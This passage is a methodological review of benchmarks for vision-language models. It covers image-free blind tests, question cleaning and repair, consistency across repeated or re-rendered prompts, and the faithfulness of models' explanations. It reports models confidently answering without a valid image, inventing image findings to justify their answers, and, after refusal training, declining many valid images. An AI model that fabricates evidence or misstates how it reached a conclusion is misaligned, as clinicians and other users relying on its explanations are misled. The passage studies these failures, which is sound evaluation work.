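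| 5. Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

In the first test, removing the images lowered GPT-4o's score by about one point on JAMA and almost 30 on NEJM. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged JAMA to be mostly solvable from the text, so a small loss there is weak evidence of how well any model interprets images.

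For the second test, the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. Without the image, four of the models scored between 34% and 38%, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which is what a clinic would want, and so had the lowest score in this test, 3.4%.

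Reordering the options of these 175 questions had less effect than the team suggests. Without images, o4-mini's accuracy did not change, although they report a drop for every model, and GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points amounts to ten questions. With the image present, accuracy stayed roughly level or rose slightly for four models and fell by about three points for o4-mini. When the models had the image, they did not depend on any advantage from the order of the options.

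The fourth test gives clearer evidence of how the blind scores arose. The team replaced the wrong options, one to four at a time, with options from unrelated questions. GPT-5's blind accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0%, the last of which is chance level. Question writers pick wrong options that resemble the right one, so the original set of options can point to the answer. With the image, the same replacement raised accuracy to between 84% and 93%, because the models could use the image to rule out options that did not fit it.

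In a variant of this test, the team replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown", which a cautious model should pick when the image is missing. Accuracy without the image rose from 37.1% to 45.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 37.7% to 42.9% for GPT-5, because the models ruled out "Unknown" and had fewer options left to choose from. Accuracy for o3 fell by about three points.

For the fifth test, the team took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. They interpret the large drops in scores as a sign that models rely on memorised pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the new image and repeated its old answer would score close to zero on the questions it had originally got right. GPT-5 originally got 83.3% right, so repeating its answers would have given it a score of at most 16.7%, whereas it scored 51.7%. It therefore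 changed its answer to match the new image in at least a third of cases. The rest of the drop may reflect memorised images, but the team acknowledges that the replacements, which came from a web search, may have been harder to read.

The team also averages the five tests into a robustness score, but this average is hard to interpret and less useful than the separate results. The first component penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is removed, while the second penalises it for keeping accuracy above chance. A model that refuses to answer without the image therefore does badly on the first and well on the second.

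### Finding and repairing weak questions

If the questions are at fault, a benchmark designer can remove them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean, in which the evaluator first tests every model in a comparison without the images. The evaluator discards each question that at least one model answered correctly, then tests all the models on the rest with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the discarded questions and removes any others that it can answer.

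B-Clean kept 428 of 1,730 questions from MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 from MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 from MicroVQA when the candidate models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy on the remaining questions was lower for eight of the nine model-benchmark pairs. It fell most steeply on MicroVQA, where GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%.

Much of this loss would occur even on a benchmark where every question required the image. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of these. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its blind answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues point out that the cleaned scores can therefore only rank the models that took part.

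The reported ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first and the other two models exchanged second and third place, finishing one point apart on one benchmark and two points apart on the other. The standard error of a score on 428 questions is about 2.3 points, so chance alone could explain the change in order.

Brown and colleagues approach the problem from the designer's side. Their diagnostic estimates what a model could learn from a test's wording, in addition to what it already knows:

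1. Discard the images and split the questions at random into five groups.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the groups.
3. Have it answer the fifth group, and record the probability it assigns to each correct option. For numerical questions, record how close its answer comes.
4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
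5. Average the scores and subtract the score that Qwen2-7B achieved before this training.

On VSI-Bench, which generates questions about indoor scenes from templates, the blind score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". On CV-Bench, the blind score rose from 47.3 to 60.3. The books are the correct answer to 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that ask whether books or another object is closer.

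In the diagnostic, training did not improve the MMMU score, which went from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images, probably from knowledge it already had. MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench look equally sound in an ordinary blind test, with scores of 24.2 and 25.5. Training raised those scores by 5.4 and 13.6 points respectively, exposing a weakness the blind test had missed.

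Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates. Its benchmark score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who reported only the gain with video would make learned answer patterns look like spatial understanding.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether removing suspect questions helps and, unlike B-Clean, compared the results with random removal. Hand-written filters removed 54% of VSI-Bench. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than random removal. The choice of diagnostic model also matters, because a simpler version based on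 hand-made statistics flagged largely different questions.

Medical questions are expensive to write, so deleting three-quarters of a benchmark is wasteful. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired flawed questions where they could. They started from six medical datasets on which 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with full input and 54.0% without images. They then looked for cues in the options that might give the answer away, such as a correct option longer than all the others. GPT-5.4 proposed minimal rewordings that removed these cues and kept the medical content and the correct answer. Seventeen model configurations answered the original and repaired versions 20 times each.

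Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on 306 questions whose answer options had their lengths repaired. It fell by 4.8 points on 101 questions where, before repair, only the correct option had mentioned a location, direction or similar detail, and by 3.5 points on 101 where a wrong option had contained a giveaway such as "always" or "never". Medical reviewers approved 142 of 150 sampled repairs.

Rewording can also make a question harder for legitimate reasons, so Wang and colleagues tracked which wrong answers the models moved to. After the length repairs, models chose the reworded wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This is consistent with models having previously rejected the option because of its form. It would also happen if the new wording were more plausible, a possibility Wang and colleagues do not rule out.

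Wang and colleagues combined filtering and repair to build MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions. Accuracy on this set falls to 5.2% without images, but it is only 26.6% with full input, not far above guessing. They classified 70 errors and attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other cause. A filter that keeps questions that are difficult for models can also keep flawed ones. Like Asadi and colleagues, they say their results do not imply that models never use images.

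### Getting models to decline

In *The Expense of Seeing*, Goyal (2026) objects to removing images at all. A model deprived of information it needs can only guess or fail, and neither outcome shows how well it reads an image it is given. Goyal proposes translating the image into text instead, for example by replacing a price chart with the table of prices behind it. If the model does better with the table, the difference measures how much performance it loses by having to read the chart. Goyal reports no experiments, and the method works only when text can convey everything the question requires.

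The objection limits what a score obtained without the image can show about visual skill. It is weaker for swapped images, since the model still receives a real picture. It does not apply to dependability, because in real use uploads fail and a clinic's software can attach the wrong patient's scan.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on inputs of this kind. These three are newer than the models in Asadi's study. Each question was paired in turn with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. The published mirage rates are percentages of all inputs, including the quarter with the correct image. When only the other inputs are counted, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76% without expressing doubt, Kimi-K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. These figures are probably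 too high because the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty.

When Miah and colleagues told the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, acceptance of invalid images fell to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi-K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. Strong models can often recognise an unsuitable image, but they do not reliably act on that recognition under an ordinary prompt. Some weaker models failed even with the instruction, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision still accepted 79% of invalid images.

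Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training. Write H(A | Q) for the uncertainty that remains about an answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) for what remains once the image is known too. They prove that the lowest possible training loss of a model that ignores images exceeds that of a model that uses them by exactly

β = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

If the question nearly determines the answer, β is close to zero and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't discourage a model from answering confidently when given one. In one experiment, further training on only valid images raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, from 45% to 96%.

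Ahmed and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first trains the connector between the image encoder and the language model to tell the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. The second presents each question with its correct image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, and trains the model to answer only when the image is correct and decline otherwise. They applied this to ten open models in 15 training runs. On 1,000 new questions, the share of invalid images that produced mirages was 45% to 88% before training and 3% to 18% after. This time the judge also had a description of the image. Mirages also became less common on MMStar, where the rate for one model fell from 38% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not work, and left the rate at 77%.

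However, the trained models also refuse some valid images. Over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average share of valid images refused rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, and in one run it reached 25%. In one run with InternVL3-8B, the model refused 44% of valid images and its accuracy fell by 17 points.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests to a clinic's model have a missing or wrong image, in the same mix as in the experiment. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent about 36 mirages and cause about 1,200 more refusals of valid images. That may be acceptable if a refusal only sends the scan to a radiologist, but not if nobody is available to read it.

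Blank images do not require this trade-off, because simple pixel statistics identify them almost perfectly, as Miah and colleagues found. Wrong images from the same field are much harder to detect, and training reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on them only from 38% to 24%. Some may be impossible to detect from the picture. For example, if the question is whether the heart is enlarged, another patient's chest X-ray looks like a suitable image.

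## Experiments that repeat, reword or re-render the question

Withholding an image shows whether a model needs it to answer. A model that does use the image may still interpret it inconsistently. Researchers test for this by repeating the identical question, changing its wording or a minor detail, or presenting the same content in another medium, such as a screenshot instead of typed text. None of this should affect the answer. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a clinic's model might give the same reading of a scan each time the question is repeated but reverse it when a doctor rephrases the question. It might also interpret typed blood results correctly but misread the same table in a photograph.

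### Elementary tasks in families of four

Humanity's First Exam, the collection by Kelly and colleagues at Google, both repeats and varies its questions. Its tasks, such as counting objects, following an arrow, reading a sign or putting a list in order, need no expertise. Each original task, or seed, has three variants that change names, clause order or picture layout but are meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. The benchmark has 136 of these four-prompt families, or 544 prompts, of which 316 include an image. Kelly and colleagues sent each prompt six times to 18 models, without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the answers with a reference answer.

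The variants in a family can have different correct answers, so the test cannot measure whether a model repeats itself. It measures whether the model is right every time. Let c be the number of correct answers among the six attempts at a prompt, and let C(c, 4) be the number of ways to choose four of those correct answers. The estimated chance that four attempts all succeed is

pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

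This equals 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and zero otherwise. The chance that all four attempts fail is C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4), and pass@4 is 1 minus that. For a family with prompts j = 1 to 4,

family pass^4 = the product over j of pass^4(j)

family pass@4 = 1 − the product over j of (1 − pass@4(j))

Family pass^4 is the estimated chance that all sixteen attempts succeed, four at each prompt. Family pass@4 is the estimated chance that at least one of them does. Kelly and colleagues average both over the 136 families and call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 attempts right has a single-attempt accuracy of 96% but a family pass^4 of 33%.

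The table gives results in percent, at the highest reasoning effort Kelly and colleagues tried for each model. The last column covers only the 51 families that test basic vision.

| Model | One attempt right | At least one of four right | All four right | All sixteen in a family right | All sixteen, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
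| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 97.8 | 93.7 | 79.1 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 76.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7 | 96.6 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 95.6 | 88.4 | 68.9 | 47.9 |
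| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 67.6 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 49.7 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 90.9 | 75.8 | 44.7 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 76.3 | 41.6 | 26.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 4.1 |

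Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points when all sixteen must succeed (the family rate). A buyer who saw only single-attempt accuracy would underestimate the difference but still choose the same model. Sorting the 18 models by single-attempt accuracy instead of by the family rate swaps only two neighbouring pairs, and the family rates within each pair are less than two points apart. On these tasks, accuracy puts the models in almost exactly the right order but greatly overstates how often a whole series of answers will be correct.

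Kelly and colleagues attribute only about half of the average shortfall to inconsistency, meaning prompts that a model failed on some of its six attempts. They attribute the other half to prompts that it failed on all six. The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly varies. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts at a prompt is only 0.4 points above its chance of four successes, so it nearly always solves a given prompt or nearly always fails it. If its errors had fallen at random on individual attempts, it would have completed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). If they had fallen on whole prompts scattered at random among the families, it would have completed about 91% (0.978⁴), close to the actual 92.4%. It resembles Model A in the earlier example, which always fails the same questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's failures are much more random, like Model B's.

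Kelly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of capability, because family pass@4 is between 99.3% and 100% for the top twelve. That measure is too lenient to support the conclusion. A model gets full marks for a family if it solves any one of the four prompts on three of its six attempts, even if it never solves the other three prompts. The pattern of errors within families is better evidence. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error have errors on only one prompt, and failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. A model that could not count at all would fail all four versions of a counting task, whereas these models usually have the general skill but fail on particular instances of it.

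### Errors concentrate in vision

Claude Fable 5.2, acting as a judge, sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). In 16% of the failing combinations of model and prompt, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting, chose the same cause 84% of the time and attributed nearly the same share to vision. Both judges are also among the models tested, and nobody checked the labels systematically. However, the scores are consistent with the judges' results, as the top nine models completed 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with images.

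More reasoning does little to improve consistency on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A longer chain of thought can help a model catch a calculation error, but if the model misread the picture at the start, the extra steps mostly build on that misreading.

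The human testers showed the opposite pattern, doing worst on mathematical and language tasks and best on vision. Across the 19 kinds of task with at least five candidate seeds, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. A manager who expects a model to do well on tasks that people find easy will therefore tend to trust it where it is weak.

### What the selection of tasks does to the scores

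Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They kept a variant only if one of seven models failed it. Later, when they cut each family from five prompts to four, they usually dropped the variant that models solved most often. Each of these choices lowers the scores. Suppose a model fails 2% of all elementary tasks, and a filter keeps one candidate in ten, including every task the model fails. The model's error rate on the resulting benchmark is 20%, and nobody can calculate the original 2% without the number of rejected candidates.

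The filter also lets in some prompts that are not hard, by chance. If each of the five models has a 1% chance of error per attempt, at least one of their twenty attempts will fail about 18% of the time, which is enough to admit the prompt. Later models will mostly solve these prompts, so the final scores are higher than the filter alone would suggest.

Sixteen of the 18 models in the table came out after the collection was complete, so their errors did not determine which tasks were included. This removes the most direct form of the bias but not all of it, because models fail on the same prompts. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 failed the same variant. A task chosen because earlier models failed it is therefore likely to be hard for later ones too. Of the seven models in the final panel, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company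 share weaknesses, the benchmark contains fewer tasks that expose OpenAI's, which may account for some of OpenAI's lead.

Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least three of four people solved with no more than pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. This selection favoured people, raising individual human accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. Even the higher figure is below the single-attempt accuracy of the top twelve models, though the models also answered the variants. A person with 90.8% accuracy whose errors were independent would get four such tasks right in a row only 68% of the time. The human testers did not repeat tasks or try the variants, so the benchmark cannot show that people are more consistent than the leading models. It does show that the models' remaining errors occur on tasks where a human colleague would not expect them.

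### Three readings of the same scientific image

For *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) chose tasks for their professional relevance, not because a model had failed them. The 161 questions concern images that biologists interpret at work, such as gels, plasmid maps and plots of cell populations. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least one other specialist answered each without seeing the reference answer. Models attempted each task three times, mainly to make the headline result, mean accuracy, more stable. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%, but each answered fewer than 17% of the tasks correctly all three times. Here too, most errors arose in reading the image. Depending on the model, 83% to 93% came from miscounting, picking the wrong value, overlooking evidence or misunderstanding the conventions of the diagram.

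Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) uses the same 161 tasks and three attempts, but its headline score is pass^3, the share of tasks a model answers correctly on all three attempts. This is a different and stricter measure than the original trial's headline score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64% (103 tasks), two tasks ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Despite the stricter measure, scores rose sharply between August and November. It is unknown how much of the rise is due to newer models, because Artificial Analysis also let the models run code and enlarge the images, whereas the original prompt contained only the images and the question.

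Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45% every time and GPT-6 Astra 63%. With 161 tasks, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of 18 points. The results divide the tasks roughly as follows:

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12% | 25% |
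| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 30% | 25% |

The models look alike only on pass@3, though Artificial Analysis presents them as similar models separated by consistency. Each task in the middle column contributes one or two correct answers out of three, so average accuracy must be between about 67% and 71% for GPT-6 Astra and between 55% and 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ordinary accuracy would therefore have ranked them in the same order, but it would not have shown that Kimi K3.1 Pro gets nearly a third of the tasks right on some attempts and wrong on others.

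### The same content as text, image or sound

LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 14 points when it received MMMU-Pro questions as screenshots. It may have misread the words, or it may have read them correctly and reasoned less well about them. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a benchmark designed to distinguish between these explanations. REST presents each question as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two, usually with the background in the image and the question in text. The questions come from three existing text benchmarks and from SoEBench, a new set of simultaneous equations that no model could have memorised.

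Each model must first transcribe the image. The main results count only questions whose letters and digits it transcribed perfectly. To keep the reading easy, van Sprang and colleagues also left out questions longer than 800 characters or with mathematical typesetting, and printed the rest in black on white at high resolution. The consistency score, which they call the Render-Equivalence Rate, is

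RER = (number of questions with the same answer in all three forms)/(total number of questions)

Three identical wrong answers count as consistent, so a second measure, the Cross-Modality Failure Rate, takes correctness into account. Of the questions a model answers correctly in at least one of the three forms, it is the share that the model gets wrong in at least one other.

REST+ also varies how the text looks. It takes 1,085 questions from MMLU, one of the text benchmarks, and presents each as text and as ten images. Nine of the images combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured type. The table gives the percentages for all 15 models, again limited to text that the model read correctly.

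| Model | Same answer, REST | Failure rate, REST | Same answer, REST+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.8 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 73.6 | 23.9 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
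| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9 | 60.9 | 24.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.9 | 63.7 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 79.3 | 14.1 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 5.8 |

Misreading explains almost none of the inconsistency. When van Sprang and colleagues added back the questions that models had transcribed badly, no model's REST score changed by more than 1.6 points. Telling models to transcribe the image before solving the problem helped some and hurt others; DeepSeek-VL2-Small's score on MMLU fell by 13 points.

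A model's accuracy can be nearly the same in each form even when its answers change. On the simultaneous equations, Mistral-Small scored 60.7% with text, 62.0% with the mixture and 62.0% with images, but it gave the same answer in all three forms to only 41.3% of the questions. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others, so comparing averages would not reveal the effect of the medium. More often the medium also shifts the average, usually in favour of text. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 84.4% on MMLU with text and 77.0% with images.

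Scores are hard to compare between models because a weak model's score partly reflects inability. A model that cannot solve an equation will seldom produce the same wrong number three times. Scores are also hard to compare between REST and REST+. Ten images give a model more chances to change its answer than one does, which tends to lower scores on REST+, but REST+ leaves out the mixed form and the mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does better on REST+, probably because its weakest results on REST were on mathematics in images. REST+ shows that colour and resolution affect accuracy even when a model transcribes the words correctly, but font does not.

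van Sprang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the models' internal vectors. They compare the vector for a piece of text with the vector for an image of it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Matching pairs are more similar than non-matching pairs, and the difference is larger in models with higher consistency scores. Models may therefore answer inconsistently because text and images occupy separate regions of the space in which they represent content. The finding is only a correlation between models, though, and stronger models may simply have both better-aligned vectors and steadier answers. To establish the cause, researchers would have to bring the vectors closer together in one model and see whether its answers became more consistent.

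*XModBench* (2025) extends the comparison to sound. Its 60,828 multiple-choice questions cover all six ways of giving the context in one medium (text, image or audio) and the options in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, was substantially less accurate when the same content came as audio instead of text, and its answers were less consistent when the context was visual than when it was text. Both this trial and REST used models that companies have since replaced. The scores of GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that the leading models of late 2026 may do better, but these results do not show by how much.

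In all of these tests the different versions agree with one another, but a model may also be given text and images that conflict. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models visual tasks along with text that matched the picture, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The models tended to follow the text even when it was wrong, and larger language models were only slightly less prone to this. A similar test could pair a scan showing a problem in the right lung with a referral letter that names the left. The letter may contain a slip, or the scan may belong to another patient, so the useful reply points out the conflict. A consistency score gives no credit for doing so.

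### Which differences should count

A model can be perfectly consistent without any skill. One that calls every chest X-ray normal gives the same answer on every attempt, in every wording and in every medium. Real models come close to this on particular inputs. In the trial by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed the spatial variant, so a user who asked again, or who checked with a second company's model, would probably have received another wrong answer.

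Some variation is harmless. In one VIALS task, models estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot from the scale beside it. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and gave the correct range in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer in 18 turns by measuring the spot against reference lines. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and inspected the image 20 times, but gave the wrong range, seemingly because it measured the printed label instead of the spot. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that AI agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but perform them in a different order. A consistency measure for answers should ignore such differences in method, and should treat "40–50 kDa" and "between 40 and 50 kilodaltons" as the same answer.

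Some altered questions should get a different answer, as with the pair of VQA-RAD questions about normal and abnormal lungs. Artificial Analysis includes negated questions like these in AA-Symmetry, which tests whether a decision holds when the options change position or wording, or when the question is negated. Comparing only the text of the answers would mark a model that correctly switches from "yes" to "no" as inconsistent, and one that says "yes" both times as consistent.

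Changing the version can also make a task harder. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of all failed attempts, which suggests that many of the supposedly equivalent prompts differed in difficulty. For example, an easy counting task can become ambiguous when two objects overlap. Kelly and colleagues had people attempt only the seeds, so they have no independent check on the difficulty of the variants. The same caution applies to small print in REST+. If people also do worse on one version, its difficulty partly explains the model's lower score, although a clinic that receives blurred scans will still want to know about that lower score.

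A good measure therefore starts from correctness on every version and every attempt. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

all-correct rate = the average over cases of the product of y over all versions and attempts

Evaluators should state how many versions and attempts went into a family rate, because the rate can only stay level or fall as they add more. They also need to draw cases from the expected use rather than from a list of past failures, and to have people attempt every version. They should count refusals separately, because a refusal usually does less harm than a confident error. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts, which reduced its family rate from 67.4% to 63.0%.

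The all-correct rate still doesn't separate cases that a model always gets wrong from cases where its answers vary, and a clinic can act on that difference. Suppose a clinic asks its model about each of 200 scans six times, using three wordings twice each. The model reads 164 scans correctly every time, gives the same wrong reading every time for 12, and varies on the other 24, where half its answers are right. Its accuracy is 88% and its all-correct rate is 82%. If the clinic sends the 24 scans with conflicting readings to a radiologist, the error rate among the remaining 176 is 6.8%. The model's readings are as consistent on the 12 scans it gets wrong as on the 164 it gets right, so the clinic can find those errors only by comparing the readings with a reliable diagnosis.

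## Experiments on the explanations that models give

When a model gives the same wrong reading every time, staff can still look for the error in its explanation. If the explanation describes a shadow in the right lung and the scan shows none, a radiologist has a reason to distrust the diagnosis before knowing the correct one. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached the diagnosis.

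### Why a convincing explanation can mislead

A model can answer while barely using its own chain of thought, just as it can answer while barely using the image. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) depict this as two routes from a model's internal vectors to its answer, one through the written reasoning and one around it. If a user asks for an explanation after the model has answered, that explanation can't have produced the answer.

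When a model explains an answer about an image, it can also misdescribe the image. Suppose a model writes that a heart is enlarged because it takes up more than half the width of the chest. Radiologists use this rule, so the inference is sound, but the heart in the scan may be narrower than that. Or the measurement may be correct, but the model based its answer on the words "history of heart failure" in the referral. A radiologist can catch a false measurement by looking at the scan, but it is much harder to tell that the model didn't use a correct one.

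Researchers often call both problems unfaithfulness, but strictly speaking, only the explanation that leaves out the role of the referral is unfaithful. If a model gets the width of the heart wrong and bases its conclusion on that width, an explanation that cites the width is still faithful, because it shows how the model reached its conclusion.

### Comparing each statement with the image

Uppaal and colleagues measure false statements about the image. A judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, describes the image, splits the chain of thought into sentences and labels each one. Perception sentences make a claim about the image, and reasoning sentences draw an inference. The judge then marks each perception sentence as matching the image or not. The unfaithful perception rate is

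UPR = (perception sentences that do not match the image)/(all perception sentences)

One question shows two solutions and asks which contains more solute. The model counts five particles in solution A and four in solution B, then concludes that A has more. An annotator marked one of the two counts as false. The conclusion follows from the counts, but it could be right or wrong depending on how far off that count is.

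The table gives percentages for four small open models on MMVP, a perception test with 300 questions. In the repair shown in the last two columns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first false sentence about what the image shows, and the tested model rewrites that sentence up to three times, then continues reasoning from there.

| Model | UPR | Accuracy | UPR after repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
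| OpenVLThinker | 11.8 | 50.7 | 2.3 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2 | 41.3 | 1.4 | 41.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4 | 35.0 | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9 | 30.7 | 3.1 | 37.3 |

Before repair, the most accurate model had the highest rate of false statements and the least accurate had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but accuracy and the rate of false statements clearly measure different things. The rate counts a false remark about the background as heavily as a misreading of the decisive detail. It also ignores omissions, so a model that describes a picture correctly but leaves out the detail needed to answer the question can still get a perfect score.

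The error rate per sentence also understates the share of explanations that contain an error. In a sample of 300 chains from ThinkLite-VL, the average chain had about 3.3 perception sentences. On MMEvalPro, a larger benchmark, 13.4% of that model's perception sentences were false. If errors were independent, about 38% of chains of average length would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because errors cluster, with up to eight in a single chain.

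The judge is better at finding claims about the image than at checking them. Its counts of perception sentences correlated at 0.93 with those of two human annotators, both from the research team, but the correlation for false sentences was 0.69, and only 0.56 on science questions. The low rates after repair also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because one Claude model judged sentences that another had already screened.

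Removing false statements did not reliably improve the answers. Accuracy fell by three points for OpenVLThinker and barely changed for Ocean-R1. When Uppaal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to find false sentences in ThinkLite-VL's reasoning, the UPR fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.0% to 32.0%. Part of the gain with Claude may therefore come from the corrections a stronger model supplied.

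*The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study, includes a manual audit of models' explanations for their medical answers as part of its sixth stress test. The audit found three recurring failures. Some correct answers came with findings that were not in the image. In other cases, the model misread the image at the start and its later steps reinforced the mistake. Some explanations went through the image region by region without getting closer to the answer. The audit gives examples but no error rates, so it cannot be used to rank models. Some of the invented findings appeared when the researchers asked GPT-5 to justify an answer it had given without an image.

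The same test also measured whether reasoning improves accuracy. On about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, asking models to think step by step lowered the accuracy of all of them except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. More reasoning effort gave o3 only small, inconsistent gains on another medical benchmark. With samples this small, chance could explain some of these results, but Kelly and colleagues later found that reasoning effort had a similarly weak effect on vision tasks in a much newer model.

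### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer moves

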